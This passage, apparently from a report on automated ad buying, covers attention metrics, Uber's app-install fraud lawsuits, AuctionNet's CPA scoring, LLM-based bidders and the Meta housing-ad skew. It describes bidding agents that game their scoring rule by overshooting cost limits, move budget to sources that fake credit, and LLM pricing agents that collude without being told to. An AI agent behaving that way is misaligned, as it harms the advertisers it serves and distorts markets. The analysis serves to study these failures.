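Such a test is practical for recall but very difficult for sales. If 20% of the first group remember the brand and 23% of the second, about 4,000 survey answers from each group would be enough to detect the difference reliably. For the typical retailer that Lewis and Rao described, detecting that one group's campaign had a quarter more effect on sales than the other's would take about 16 million people in each group. Recall is therefore the natural thing to study, but a study that reports only recall is evidence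 about memory, not sales. Who pays for the study and keeps the data also matters, because a vendor that sells attention scores profits from a strong result.

### Buying the most seconds per dollar

Suppose attention does predict recall better than viewability, and the cereal company tells its agent to maximise attention seconds per dollar. The agent can choose from three placements, with invented numbers:

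| | Skippable video, cooking channels | Unskippable video, looped nursery rhymes | Pinned banner, MFA site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price per 1,000 ads | $12 | $8 | $2 |
| Share viewable | 95% | 95% | 90% |
| Viewable ads per dollar | 79 | 119 | 450 |
| Attention per ad | 6 seconds | 8 seconds | 0.8 seconds |
| Attention seconds per dollar | 500 | 1,000 | 400 |
| Extra people who remember the brand, per 1,000 ads | 12 | 4 | 0.5 |
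| Cost per extra person | $1 | $2 | $4 |

With a budget of $12,000, an agent that maximises viewability chooses the banner and makes 3,000 more people remember the cereal. An agent that maximises attention chooses the nursery rhymes and makes 6,000 more people remember it. The better proxy doubles the result, as its defenders argue, but the same budget spent on the cooking channels would have made 12,000 more people remember the cereal.

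The attention on the nursery-rhyme channels may be genuine. Toddlers watch them on a parent's tablet, can't skip the ad, and don't make the purchases. A compliant attention metric must confirm that a person is present but need not identify them. Measuring attention to the content wouldn't reveal the problem either, because toddlers pay attention to the content too.

Numerical floors don't help much here. All three placements would pass a viewability floor of 70%. A floor of five attention seconds per ad usefully removes the banner but leaves the nursery rhymes ahead. They stay ahead, by 600 to 500, even if the company counts each forced second as only 0.6 of a voluntary one. The discount has to exceed half before the agent chooses a different placement, and a fall in the channel's price would reverse that choice.

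A ban on unskippable ads would work, but it would also rule out good ones, such as those in a broadcaster's streamed dramas. Separate budgets for skippable and unskippable ads, in keeping with the guidelines' advice on benchmarks, would limit the damage, though the agent could still spend the whole unskippable budget on videos watched by toddlers. Excluding children's channels would prevent that, but the agent could still buy ads on ten-hour recordings of rain that play to people who are asleep, where a model based on device signals may well predict plenty of attention. The surest limit is an inclusion list of channels that somebody has checked, enforced whatever the price. Within that list, attention seconds per dollar is a reasonable way to choose between ads of the same format.

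Buying agents need the same limit in writing. In *Ad Tech's Agentic Arms Race Is Solving the Wrong Problem*, the consultant Alanna Laforet imagines an unsavoury site with high completion rates and low prices. An agent would favour the site, though a human planner would block it at once. Her example is hypothetical, but made-for-advertising sites had those qualities, and ordinary bidding software bought their ad space in large quantities. She suggests that companies write down which surroundings for their ads are unacceptable even when the numbers are good.

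An agent that buys only from an inclusion list can't discover good sites missing from it. ANA suggests spending 95% of the budget on listed sites and 5% in open auctions to find new ones, which join the list only if they meet the advertiser's standards. For the cereal company, that would put at most $600 of the $12,000 at risk. The advertiser also has to check that its suppliers obey the list. The law firm Reed Smith, which worked on the 2023 study, advises clients to secure the right to audit their agency's transaction data and to agree on remedies in advance, because blocking tools often let a significant number of MFA sites through.

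## Uber's app-install campaigns: paying for conversions that others can fake

Uber came to believe that many of the companies it paid for app installs had shown people no useful ads. By Uber's account, these companies reported fake clicks, waited for people to install the app on their own, and billed Uber for those installs. In 2017 Uber cut most of its spending on ads for new riders, and a former executive says the number of installs hardly changed.

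### How an install gets credited

An app ad and the install that follows happen in different places, so someone has to match the two records. Uber used a measurement company called TUNE to do this. When someone opens a new app for the first time, a company like TUNE searches its log for recent ad clicks from the same phone. Under a last-click rule, the seller that reported the latest click gets the credit and the payment. If there is no recent click, the install counts as organic, meaning it came without an ad.

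Sellers can fake clicks because they report the clicks themselves. In click flooding, a seller reports clicks for huge numbers of phones whose owners clicked nothing. Suppose it does this for 5 million phones, and one owner in 1,000 installs Uber unprompted that week. If nobody reports a later click, the seller gets credit for 5,000 installs, and at $20 each, Uber owes it $100,000.

A seller can also fake an ad click when an install is about to happen. Kevin Frisch, who ran Uber's performance marketing in 2017, described phone apps that claimed to save battery power and watched for someone searching the app store for Uber. As the person finished typing the name, the app reported an ad click. Because this click comes so late, it also takes the credit from any honest seller whose ad did persuade the person.

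In both cases the new customer is a real person, and only the seller's claim to have caused the install is false. Other sellers also fake the customer, using software that installs the app or fills in a form. A remedy for one kind of fraud can completely miss the other.

### How Uber noticed

Uber bought many of its installs through Fetch, a London mobile-advertising agency owned by Japan's Dentsu. Fetch spread the money over ad networks, which resell space in other companies' apps and sites. Uber paid Fetch $82.5 million between 2015 and March 2017, according to court documents reported by Parker, who covered the first lawsuit for Campaign Asia. AdExchanger's *Uber Sues Fetch Over Mobile Ads* (2017), citing The Wall Street Journal, says the contract required Uber to pay only for ads that led to installs. Such a contract shifts the risk that an ad fails to the seller, but it protects the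 buyer only if the seller can't fake installs.

The first warning came early in 2017, when people complained that Uber's ads were appearing on Breitbart, a right-wing news site that Uber had told Fetch to avoid. According to MediaPost's *Uber Files Lawsuit Against Fetch Media For Ad Fraud*, Uber later alleged that clicks recorded as coming from two game apps had really come from Breitbart.

Frisch told the rest of the story years later in a podcast interview, not under oath. According to Birmingham's *How Uber Learned It Had A Huge Ad Fraud Problem*, Frisch cut off every network that might be placing ads on Breitbart. Those networks accounted for about 10% of the nearly $150 million a year that Uber spent on attracting riders. The number of new riders didn't fall, even though a "Delete Uber" campaign was driving customers away at the time.

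Frisch's team then went through the logs. One app with about 1,000 monthly users had supposedly produced 20,000 installs. *The digital advertising rip-off* (Crouth, 2021) reports that some people appeared to have downloaded the app within two seconds of seeing an ad. Uber eventually stopped spending $100 million of the $150 million and, in Frisch's words, "basically saw no change" in rider installs.

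Uber made a similar claim in the complaint it filed against five ad networks in June 2019. It alleged that when it suspended the campaign in March 2017, organic installs rose by almost exactly as much as credited installs fell. AdExchanger's *Is Uber's New Ad Fraud Lawsuit Futile Or Game Changing?* calls this a telltale sign of stolen credit. But the matching rise shows only that total installs stayed nearly flat, which would also have happened if Uber had shown genuine ads to people who were going to install the app anyway, as eBay did with its frequent customers.

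The better evidence of fraud is in the logs. The complaint describes a flashlight app with 54,735 daily users that supposedly produced 55,430 clicks on Uber ads each day. Two of the networks had said they bought ad space through the ad exchange MoPub, but MoPub told Uber it was unaware of any such purchases. The networks also often failed to supply the phone's ID, so TUNE had to match clicks to installs by traits that many phones share. This makes it easier for a fake click to match an unrelated install.

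Crouth calls the affair a fraud worth more than $100 million, which goes further than Frisch's account. The $100 million was a year's spending, and some of it may have bought real but useless ads. Most of it probably didn't go through Fetch, which received $82.5 million over 27 months, or about $37 million a year. Uber also didn't run a randomised test, so growth from some other cause could have hidden a loss of installs. But that growth would have had to replace nearly all the installs credited to two-thirds of the budget, which would have been quite a coincidence.

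### How the lawsuits ended

Uber sued Fetch in federal court in September 2017, claiming at least $50 million in damages. It alleged that Fetch had billed it for nonexistent or fraudulent ads and kept rebates that belonged to Uber. Reuters' *Uber is sued over payment for mobile ads it called fraudulent* (2018) reports that Uber withdrew the suit on 22 December and said it would pursue related claims in state court. Fetch then sued for $19.7 million in unpaid invoices. Fetch said it had helped Uber monitor fraud, though it wasn't obliged to, and had helped register more than 35 million riders. Uber's complaint was that many riders would have signed up without the ads, so the number of registrations doesn't refute it.

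Guillaume Lelait, the US head of Fetch, told AdExchanger, "Fraud existed and we were both aware of it" (*Fetch's New US CEO Deals With Ongoing Uber Lawsuit*). He said Uber and Fetch had been tackling it together and that Uber's claims had no merit. A federal judge paused Fetch's suit because it duplicated the state case (Courthouse News, *More Uber Disputes*). Uber eventually dropped its suit against Fetch (AdExchanger, *Inside Uber's Fraud Suit Against Phunware*).

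Phunware, a Texas company and one of the ad networks, had sued Uber over unpaid bills in 2017, and Uber countersued. By July 2019 Uber was alleging that fraud had cost it $17 million. It accused Phunware of click flooding, of using pages that sent visitors to the app store without a click, and of writing software to disguise where the ads ran. In one alleged case, Phunware reported that clicks from a pornography search site came from the game "Temple Run 2". Uber concluded that about 90% of the installs it had paid Phunware for were organic, according to a court filing quoted in CHEQ's *10 crucial lessons from the 6m Uber ad fraud settlement*. That is one party's estimate, and CHEQ sells protection against ad fraud.

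The court ruled against Phunware as a punishment for its conduct in the lawsuit. On 12 August 2020 it struck out Phunware's complaint and its answer to Uber's claims, according to Phunware's *Settlement Agreement and Mutual General Release* (2020). Uber's lawyers, Reed Smith (2021), say that Phunware had destroyed evidence, including a whistleblower's files and the logs of where the ads ran, and that the court entered a default judgment, which a court can give when one side has no valid defence on file. This makes Uber's account more believable, but the court never tested the allegations about the ads at a trial.

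Phunware and its insurers agreed in October 2020 to pay Uber $6 million, and every party denied wrongdoing. Phunware's *Form 8-K* (2021) records the last payment in September 2021. Uber therefore recovered about a third of the $17 million, before legal costs, roughly five years after it first suspected Phunware.

Taptica, one of the five networks Uber sued in 2019, denied the claims. In its *Update re Uber lawsuit and Proposed Share Buy Back* (2019), Taptica said it had never dealt with Uber directly and that Fetch had approved its invoices every month. Its parent company later paid $1.7 million to settle, without any court finding of wrongdoing, according to Alliance News' *Tremor To Pay USD1.7 Million To Settle Uber Lawsuit* (2020).

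### Why the agent moves money to the fake source

Augustine Fou, an independent ad-fraud researcher, told AdExchanger that part of the blame lay with "the advertiser who pushed for more volume and more installs". An agent that minimises the cost per install applies the same pressure automatically.

Suppose an agent has $24,000 a week and starts by dividing it equally among three sources. Source A produces installs for $20 each, and source B for $25. Another 4,000 people install the app each week without any ad. Source C produces no installs, but claims credit for organic ones and charges $10 for each. It can undercut the others because it has almost no costs. At the end of each week, the agent moves half of A's budget and half of B's to the source with the lowest reported cost per install.

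| Week | Spent on A | Spent on B | Spent on C | Credited installs | Reported cost per install | Installs the ads caused | All installs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $8,000 | $8,000 | $8,000 | 1,520 | $15.79 | 720 | 4,720 |
| 2 | $4,000 | $4,000 | $16,000 | 1,960 | $12.24 | 360 | 4,360 |
| 3 | $2,000 | $2,000 | $20,000 | 2,180 | $11.01 | 180 | 4,180 |
| 4 | $1,000 | $1,000 | $22,000 | 2,290 | $10.48 | 90 | 4,090 |

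The reported cost falls by a third and credited installs rise by half, while the ads cause an eighth as many installs as before. The last column shows the problem, but the agent's target doesn't include it. A cost limit doesn't help either, because a ceiling of $20 per install would exclude B, which is honest, and keep C.

The comparison favours C even more if C also takes credit for installs that the others caused. If C's late clicks get credit for 100 of the 400 installs that A caused in the first week, A's reported cost per install rises from $20 to $26.67, which gives the agent another reason to leave A.

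Fake form submissions can mislead a bidding agent in a similar way, even if the advertiser pays per click. Suppose an insurance broker is willing to pay $50 for each completed quote form. A thousand clicks from a news app bring 20 forms, all from real people. A thousand clicks from a game bring 100 forms, but a program submitted 90 of them. The agent estimates conversion rates of 2% and 10%, so it bids $1 per click on the news app and $5 on the game. The correct bid for the game is 50 cents, because only 1% of its clicks produce a form from a real person.

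If the broker pays $5 per click, each form from the game costs exactly $50 in the report, but each real person costs $500. The game's owner earns money from the clicks, so they have a reason to run a program that fills in the forms. But ordinary spam software that fills in every form it finds could cause the same error without anyone trying to cheat the broker.

### Bots that the filters let through

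Many advertisers pay verification companies to keep bots away from their ads. In March 2025 the research firm Adalytics reported that major ad platforms had served ads to bots running in data centres, despite saying publicly that they filtered such traffic before bidding. These bots identify themselves as software, so they should be the easiest to exclude.

The Adalytics study drew on more than 1,000 terabytes of traffic from 2019 to 2025 and focused on three known kinds of bot, according to MediaCat's *Bots are getting through, claims Adalytics report*. Tools from two large verification companies, DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science, often failed to block the bots and sometimes labelled them as human. Some of the ads shown to the bots were for Google's own products.

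DoubleVerify's *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* calls the findings inaccurate. According to Campaign Asia, the company says that it removes self-declared bots from the count after the bid, in line with industry standards, and blocks only more sophisticated bots before it. If that is right, letting self-declared bots through was a design choice and tells us little about how well the company catches sophisticated ones. But some buyers thought they were paying for real-time filtering. AdExchanger's *Verification Providers Missed Easy-To-Spot Bots, Says Adalytics* reports that one expected it because of how the tools were described inside The Trade Desk, a large ad-buying platform.

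AdExchanger's *The Ad Industry's Bot Problem Is Worse Than We Thought* notes that it isn't clear whether advertisers paid for these ads. Removing bot traffic from the invoice protects the budget, but the agent still learns from that traffic unless it is also removed from the agent's data. An agent that pursues sales lowers its estimate of a site where bots never buy and bids less there, so those bots do limited harm. Much more damage comes from bots that complete the action the advertiser wants, because they lead the agent to bid more.

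None of these filters would have solved Uber's main problem, because they check for non-human visitors and Frisch said Uber knew its new riders were human.

### What each remedy costs

An obvious remedy is to pay for something harder to fake. A seller can profit from inventing a customer whenever the payment exceeds the cost of the fake. Filling in a form with a script costs almost nothing. Faking a first Uber trip means paying a fare, but if the fare is $8 and Uber pays the seller $20, the seller still makes $12. If Uber paid the $20 only after a third trip, the seller would spend $24 on fares and lose $4.

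Stolen credit is different because a real rider pays the fare. Frisch said that Uber was already paying when a rider took a first trip, and the networks could still claim riders who had come on their own. The contract described in the press paid for installs, so the terms may have differed between sellers. Delaying payment until the third or thirtieth trip would reduce the number of riders a seller could bill for, but Uber would still be paying for riders the seller had done nothing to attract.

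Later events also give the agent less data to learn from. If one install in ten leads to a third trip, 400 installs produce 40 events. Random variation is typically about 5% for a count of 400 and about 16% for a count of 40. If users usually take a month to reach their third trip, the agent in the example spends about $96,000 before it gets its first good information. Honest sellers will also want a higher price, since they now lose money when people dislike the app.

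Advertisers could also keep paying for installs but hold the money for a month while someone checks the logs. This would catch two-second installs and apps with more clicks than users, and refusing a payment is much cheaper than suing to recover it. Frisch thought advertisers needed their own analysts because the fraudsters kept changing their methods. Advertisers would therefore have to pay those analysts' salaries, and honest sellers would have to wait for their money.

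An agent that treats conversions that haven't arrived yet as failures will undervalue slow sources. The usual correction divides the conversions so far by the share that normally arrive in that time. If 40% arrive within a week, 20 conversions in the first week suggest an eventual 50. But a seller that claims installs just as they begin gets all its conversions immediately, and the same correction would turn 50 of them into 125. The agent needs a separate estimate of the delay for each source, and it takes time to build one for a new source.

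A holdout experiment tests the seller's claim directly. In the first week of the example, C claims 800 installs. Suppose the advertiser turns C off in a random half of its regions. If the claim is true, those regions should have about 400 fewer installs than the rest, while chance alone would move the difference by only about 70. Real regions also differ in weather and events, so the actual margin of error is wider. Lewis and Rao showed how hard it is to tell whether an ordinary campaign pays for itself, but a false claim to a sixth of all installs is much easier to check. If C were honest, the advertiser would lose about 400 installs during the test and save the $4,000 it would have paid for them.

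Small sellers are harder to test. One that claims 50 installs a week should make a difference of 25, which is too small to distinguish from normal variation. The advertiser can switch off a hundred such sellers together, roughly as Uber did, and learn that the group claims too many installs, but not which sellers are honest.

A seller that invents customers can also pass a holdout test that counts installs, because its bots can install the app only in regions where it gets paid, making the ads appear to have caused the installs. The test has to count something that costs more to fake than the seller earns, such as repeat trips. The holdout then exposes sellers that take credit for customers who would have come anyway, while counting repeat trips exposes those that invent customers. This test needs more time and more riders than one that counts installs.

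While the advertiser waits for the result, it can forbid the agent to increase spending on any source that hasn't passed. In the example, this would have kept spending on C at $8,000 a week instead of letting it reach $22,000. The rule would also delay increases for a good new source by just as long, and the advertiser would lose any extra installs that source could have brought in the meantime.

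## Alibaba's bidding benchmark: a cost limit written as a penalty

An advertiser can forbid its agent to raise spending on an untested source, but the rule only helps if the agent can't break it. In AuctionNet, a simulated ad market from the Chinese online retailer Alibaba, an agent cannot spend more than its budget. The limit on CPA is much weaker, because an agent that exceeds its target only loses part of its score. Researchers at several companies have since built bidding agents to do well on this score, so it matters which breaches raise the score.

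### Forty-eight agents in a simulated market

In *AuctionNet*, Su, Huo and colleagues (2024) trained one model on Alibaba's records to generate artificial shoppers and another to predict how likely each shopper is to click an ad and buy. A simulated campaign offers more than 500,000 chances to show an ad, divided into 48 time steps. Forty-eight agents with different budgets and targets compete for these chances, using methods that range from simple feedback rules to neural networks trained on past auctions. At each step, an agent picks one number and multiplies its predicted conversions by it to get its bids. The three highest bidders each win a slot, and each winner pays the next-highest bid below its own if its ad appears.

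AuctionNet supplied the market for a 2024 competition at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. The competition ran for four months and attracted more than 1,500 teams. NeurIPS's *Auto-Bidding in Large-Scale Auctions* promised entrants a system with the characteristics of real markets. AuctionNet lacks an important one, because Su and colleagues assume that the predicted rates of clicks and purchases are accurate. Its agents never have to deal with customers who would have bought anyway or programs that fill in forms. The benchmark therefore measures how well an agent bids towards a target, but not whether the target is a good one.

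When agents have a CPA limit, the scoring rule is:

score = conversions × min{(target CPA / actual CPA)^β, 1}

An agent that meets its target keeps credit for all its conversions. If it exceeds the target, the fraction reduces its score, and β sets how quickly. Su and colleagues write that β is typically 3. *Auto-bidding in real-time auctions via Oracle Imitation Learning* (Chiappa and Wang, 2024) and *Constrained Auto-Bidding via Generative Response Modeling* (Yang, Zuo and Kim, 2026) both use the benchmark with β set to 2. Yang and colleagues call this version the official score.

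### What the penalty permits

With an exponent of 2, an agent that exceeds its target by 20% has its score multiplied by 1/1.2², or 0.694. The breach pays if it brings in more than 44% extra conversions. (With an exponent of 3, the multiplier is 0.579 and the breach needs 73% more.)

Suppose the target is $10 per conversion and an agent can get 100 conversions for $1,000, or 150 for $1,800. The first option scores 100. The second costs an average of $12 per conversion and scores 104, so an agent that maximises the score chooses it. If each conversion earns the business $12 before advertising, the first option makes $200 and the second only breaks even.

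The rule also determines how much the agent will pay for one more conversion. Write N for conversions, C for spending and T for the target. Above the target, the score is:

N · (T / (C/N))² = T² · N³ / C²

A small extra purchase raises this as long as its cost per conversion is less than 1.5 times the current average. An agent whose average is exactly $10 will therefore pay up to $15 for the next conversion, and once its average has reached $12, it will pay up to $18. The highest price it will pay keeps rising as it overshoots, even though the penalty also grows.

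The budget limits the incentive to exceed the CPA limit. If an agent would spend its whole budget either way, a higher average cost means fewer conversions, so it gains nothing by exceeding the limit. It can gain only when staying within the limit would leave money unspent.

This happens often in the benchmark. Chiappa and Wang compared several bidders over 1,000 test campaigns. A cautious bidder based on linear programming spent only 55% of its budget and averaged 338 conversions and a score of 332, so penalties barely reduced its score. Their own bidder spent 99% of its budget and averaged 611 conversions and a score of 466. Penalties reduced its score by almost a quarter, but it still scored 40% higher than the cautious bidder.

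Better forecasting doesn't remove the breaches. To train their bidder, Chiappa and Wang built an "oracle" that knows all the traffic and prices of a campaign in advance. It recalculates the score after each purchase and stops where the score is highest. The best version averaged 650 conversions but scored only 533, the same loss as if every campaign had overshot its target by about 10%. With so many conversions, luck can explain only a little of this loss. The oracle breaches the limit mostly because doing so maximises the score.

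Chiappa and Wang acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that CPA stays within the limit. The team behind the method came first in the official phase of the competition and sixth in the final, according to Chiappa and Gangopadhyay's *General Track Winner (Dsat2) Presentation*.

The penalty is still much better than leaving the limit out. *DRIVE* (2026) tested a bidder that chooses among candidate bids using a model that estimates their long-run value. The bidder often broke the CPA limit when the model learned from conversions alone, and did so less often when the penalty was added to the model's training.

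### A penalty, an adjusted price or an outside cap

A second way to apply the limit is to correct the bids during the campaign, by updating the price λ from the derivation of the optimal bid as results arrive. Yang and colleagues at Naver, a South Korean internet company, trained a model to forecast the remaining traffic and how total cost and conversions will respond to higher or lower bids. At each step, their software calculates the highest bid level that the budget allows and the highest that the CPA target allows, and uses the lower one.

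Suppose an agent with a target of $10 per conversion has spent $500 on 40 conversions halfway through a campaign, which is $100 over. If it expects 60 more conversions, it can spend at most $500 on them, or $8.33 each, so it lowers its bids. The agent is trying to meet the limit, and extra conversions can't make up for exceeding it. It can still exceed the limit if its forecast is wrong or the final hour is expensive. Yang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the possible overshoot grows in proportion to the forecasting error.

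They also measured how often bidders broke their limits, first in normal conditions and then after a change that training had not covered, either rivals having 10% more money or the CPA target falling by a fifth. Their bidder's violation rate rose from 6.5% to 9.8%. For a Decision Transformer, a neural network that chooses actions to reach a requested total result, it rose from 10.8% to 28.7%. For a simpler feedback controller with no forecast, it rose from 8.2% to 15.3%. Much of the protection therefore seems to come from correcting the bids, even without a forecast.

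The third way is to have a system outside the agent block the action. AuctionNet enforces the budget this way, ignoring any bid the agent can't afford. That works because a bid's maximum cost is fixed before the auction. The system can't enforce a limit on average CPA in the same way, because conversions happen after the auction. The nearest equivalent is to block every bid above the target CPA multiplied by the predicted chance of a conversion. If the predictions are right, the average can't exceed the target, but the agent can no longer use cheap conversions to offset expensive ones.

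Suppose ten conversions are available at $6 each and twenty at $14. The target is $10, the budget is ample, and each conversion earns $12.

| How the limit works | Conversions | Average cost | AuctionNet score | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the score | 30 | $11.33 | 23.4 | $20 |
| Bids adjusted to meet the average | 20 | $10.00 | 20 | $40 |
| No bid above $10 | 10 | $6.00 | 10 | $60 |

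Here the score ranks the three in reverse order of profit. If each conversion earned $20, the profits would be $260, $200 and $140, and the penalty would give the best result. The AuctionNet formula applies the same exchange rate to every advertiser, whatever its margins.

A penalty therefore suits an advertiser that would accept a higher cost for more sales and can say how much higher. An advertiser that knows its margin could drop the target and have the agent maximise profit. Adjusted bids suit an average that has to hold over weeks, where an occasional miss does little harm. An outside cap suits limits that must never be broken, such as total spending or the list of permitted sites, provided the system can check them before the agent acts. These methods can be combined. For example, an agent can aim for an average CPA while the platform blocks any single bid above, say, three times the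 target.

### Language models that choose the strategy

Researchers at Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, have built two bidding systems around language models. Neither asks the language model to price individual ads.

In the first, *LBM* (Li, Cai and colleagues, 2026), a language model reads the campaign's recent results and briefly reasons in writing about whether to bid more or less. A smaller model combines this text with the detailed figures and decides how much to change the bidding parameters. An ordinary formula then computes each bid. Platforms typically adjust these parameters at intervals of up to half an hour, so the larger model has plenty of time to run.

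Existing agents sometimes raise their bids when the CPA is already far above the limit, which a person would rarely do. Li and colleagues were partly responding to this behaviour. After fine-tuning, their model was more likely to lower bids when the CPA was too high and to raise them when it was below the limit.

On AuctionNet, LBM averaged 382 conversions and a score of 348, compared with 371 and 334 for the best bidder without a language model. But when Li and colleagues trained a Decision Transformer with a reward that took the CPA limit into account, it scored 343, so a better-specified target removed much of LBM's advantage. Versions with language models of 3 billion and 32 billion parameters performed almost identically.

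LBM stays within the CPA limit only as far as its models have learned to. Its average cost was 4% below the target, but it still lost about 9% of its conversions to penalties, so some campaigns must have gone well over the target. Before the fine-tuning, its average cost was 2% above the target. All these results come from simulations.

The second system, *HOBA* (Wu, Bai and colleagues, 2026), has more checks and was tested live. OpenAI's GPT-4o sets the limits once an hour, including the highest and lowest permitted bids and the pace of spending. Every two minutes, a small learning program chooses one of at least five conventional bidders, and that bidder prices each ad.

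Ordinary software checks GPT-4o's output before anything uses it. The output must have the right format, and each number must fall within a fixed range. If the output fails, the software queries GPT-4o again up to three times, and if those attempts also fail, it keeps the last valid settings. It also clips bids to the hourly bounds and limits how far a bid can move from the previous one, typically to 20%.

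Wu and colleagues say the clipping guarantees that every bid meets the budget and CPA limits. This can't be right for the CPA, because the fixed range allows bids of up to three times the target. The printed formula also applies the 20% limit last. If the previous bid was $30 and GPT-4o cuts the maximum from $30 to $10, the next bid can't go below $24, which breaks the new bound. The software would probably correct this within a few bids, but a hard bound should come after every other step.

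The one-week live test in December 2025 compared HOBA with Kuaishou's existing system on 4,982 campaigns. The share of spending in campaigns that missed their CPA target fell by about a third, from 10.0% to 6.8%. Conversion value rose 8.1%, but the return on spending rose only 3.3%, so more than half of the gain in conversion value came from spending more of the advertisers' budgets.

This is good evidence that the whole system beat the old one, but it doesn't show how much GPT-4o contributed. In simulation, removing GPT-4o reduced the score by 7.1%, while removing the program that chooses among bidders reduced it by 10.7%. Replacing GPT-4o with a small neural network recovered about a third of the 7.1% loss. Wu and colleagues averaged the best five of 30 trials for each configuration, which favours bidders whose results vary widely.

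As with Google's August change, the two groups competed in the same auctions, so some of HOBA's extra conversions may have come from the control group. If every advertiser used HOBA, that part of the gain would disappear. Kuaishou later moved all its campaigns to HOBA and reported a slightly larger improvement in returns, but by then it had no control group.

### When every bidder follows a target

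Most tests on AuctionNet can't show what happens when everyone adopts a better agent. Chiappa and Wang replay the rivals' recorded bids and assume the new agent doesn't affect those bids. Yang and colleagues also hold the other 47 bidders fixed in their main comparison. Real rivals would notice the higher prices and respond.

Economic theory gives a limit on how badly a market of such agents can allocate ads. Suppose one search is worth $100 to a boot shop, measured at its own target, and nothing to anyone else. A second search is worth $1 to the boot shop and $99 to a furniture shop. In a second-price auction, the boot shop wins the first search for almost nothing, so it has spent far less than its target allows. Its agent can then outbid the furniture shop for the second search and still meet the target, because it pays about $99 in total for $101 of value. The market delivers that $101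 of value out of a possible $199.

This is almost the worst possible case. According to the survey by Aggarwal and colleagues, agents with average-cost targets achieve at least half the best possible total value in second-price auctions. The short proof divides the ads into those that go to the advertiser who values them most and those that go to someone else.

- The first group alone delivers all the value it could, so the market's total value is at least the best possible value of that group.
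- For each ad in the second group, the winner pays at least what the ad was worth to the advertiser who should have had it, because that advertiser's agent bid at least that much. Since every agent meets its target, total payments can't exceed the market's total value. The total is therefore also at least the best possible value of the second group.

Adding the two gives twice the market's total on one side and the best possible value of all the ads on the other.

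The proof assumes accurate predictions of value, truthful targets and agents that meet them. It also assumes that every agent bids at least its target cost for each expected conversion. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* (2025) makes the same assumption, on the grounds that such an agent never does better by bidding less. But an agent that is running out of money may well bid less, so the result doesn't apply directly to AuctionNet, where every agent has a budget. Soft limits also weaken the guarantee. If agents overshoot their targets by up to 20%, payments can reach 1.2 times the value received, and the same proof guarantees only 1/2.2, or about 45%. These are worst-case figures and don't measure how much value real markets lose.

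### Why an advertiser might misstate its target

An advertiser whose agent tends to overshoot its target by 10% has reason to ask for $9.10 when it wants $10. This works even if rivals don't react. An advertiser may also misstate its target strategically, because doing so can change what rivals' agents do.

Suppose two shops are each willing to pay an average of $20 per sale, and two groups of searches are up for auction. Shop A expects two sales from either group. Shop B expects five sales from the first group and half a sale from the second. If A states its true target, its agent may bid $40 for each group. B's agent can win both for $80, or $14.55 per sale, and A gets nothing.

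If A claims a target of $30, its agent bids $60 for each group. Winning both would now cost B $120, or $21.82 per sale, which is over its limit, so B's agent has to give up the second group. If B bids only its target there, A pays $10 for two sales, or $5 each, well below what it was really willing to pay.

The trick can fail because B's agent is still far below its target on the first group, so it might keep bidding almost $60 for the second. A would then pay nearly $30 per sale and exceed its true limit.

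Alimohammadi, Mehta and Perlroth (2023), in *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World*, proved that advertisers can sometimes gain by misreporting a target or a budget, in both first-price and second-price auctions. Their test is strict because it compares the worst outcome after a true report with the best outcome after a false one. *Risk-Averse and Optimistic Advertiser Incentive Compatibility in Auto-bidding* instead compares the worst outcomes of the two reports, and separately the best, and finds that in second-price auctions a true report then does at least as well as a false one. In the example, A could also have won the second group with its true target if its agent had bid more aggressively, so the lie helps only by moving the two agents to an outcome that was already possible.

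This mathematical evidence shows that the opportunity exists, but not that many advertisers use it. Most would struggle to, because they don't know their rivals' targets. Advertisers do set targets that differ from their true limits, but the smec client that adjusted its Google target to match its Adobe records was correcting a measurement.

### Low prices without an agreement

Bidding agents might also learn to keep prices low without anyone telling them to. Suppose two agents each value an ad slot at $10 in a repeated first-price auction. If they compete hard, both bid close to $10 and make almost nothing. If both bid $2 and win half the time, each makes $4 per auction on average, at the seller's expense.

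Banchio and Skrzypacz (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design*, simulated agents that learn such bids through Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error method. The agents settled on bids well below the value of the slot in first-price auctions but not in second-price auctions. Banchio and Skrzypacz attribute the difference to a first-price bidder's incentive to beat its rival by only one small step. When one agent tries a low bid, the other can profit by lowering its own bid too, and the two can end up at low prices again after a period of experimentation.

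They also found that telling bidders after each auction the lowest bid that would have won partly remedies this. An agent with this information can quickly see when a slightly higher bid would have won, so competition increases. Google introduced such a report when it switched to first-price auctions.

Language models may reach similar results faster. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had language-model agents set prices for competing firms. The agents quickly reached prices above the competitive level without being told to collude, and seemingly harmless changes to the wording of their instructions substantially affected the prices. The researchers found related effects in auctions. An advertiser could therefore unintentionally change how hard its agent competes by rewording a brief.

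Both sets of experiments are simulations with few competitors, and the agents maximise profit. An agent with a CPA target is not rewarded for saving money, so when prices fall it raises its bids until it reaches its target or runs out of budget. That probably makes quiet cooperation harder to sustain among the agents most advertisers use now than among agents that maximise profit.

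## Meta's housing ads: a fairness limit set by law

A landlord who advertises a flat on Facebook and asks only for cheap clicks may reach mostly men, or mostly white people, without asking to. A target CPA doesn't protect the people who never see the ad, because it only controls the advertiser's costs. Showing a housing ad to a skewed audience can also be illegal in the United States, where the Fair Housing Act forbids housing discrimination by race, sex and several other characteristics. In 2022 Facebook's owner, Meta, agreed with the US Justice Department to limit the skew and to meet numerical targets for doing so.

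### How cheap clicks produce a skewed audience

Suppose the landlord has $100 to spend, and men and women both click on the ad 1% of the times they see it. Showing the ad a thousand times costs $5 for men and $8 for women, because more advertisers are competing to reach women. A click therefore costs 50 cents from a man and 80 cents from a woman. An agent that maximises clicks spends the whole $100 on men, and no woman sees the ad.

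A difference in predicted response has the same effect. If prices were equal but the predicted click rate was 1.2% for men and 1% for women, the agent would again show the ad to men first. Real audiences are less lopsided because prices and predictions also vary within each group, but a small difference between groups can still produce a large difference in who sees the ad.

In *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019), the economists Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker studied a real ad campaign for careers in science and technology. Its sponsors wanted men and women to see the ad equally, but fewer women saw it because young women cost more to reach.

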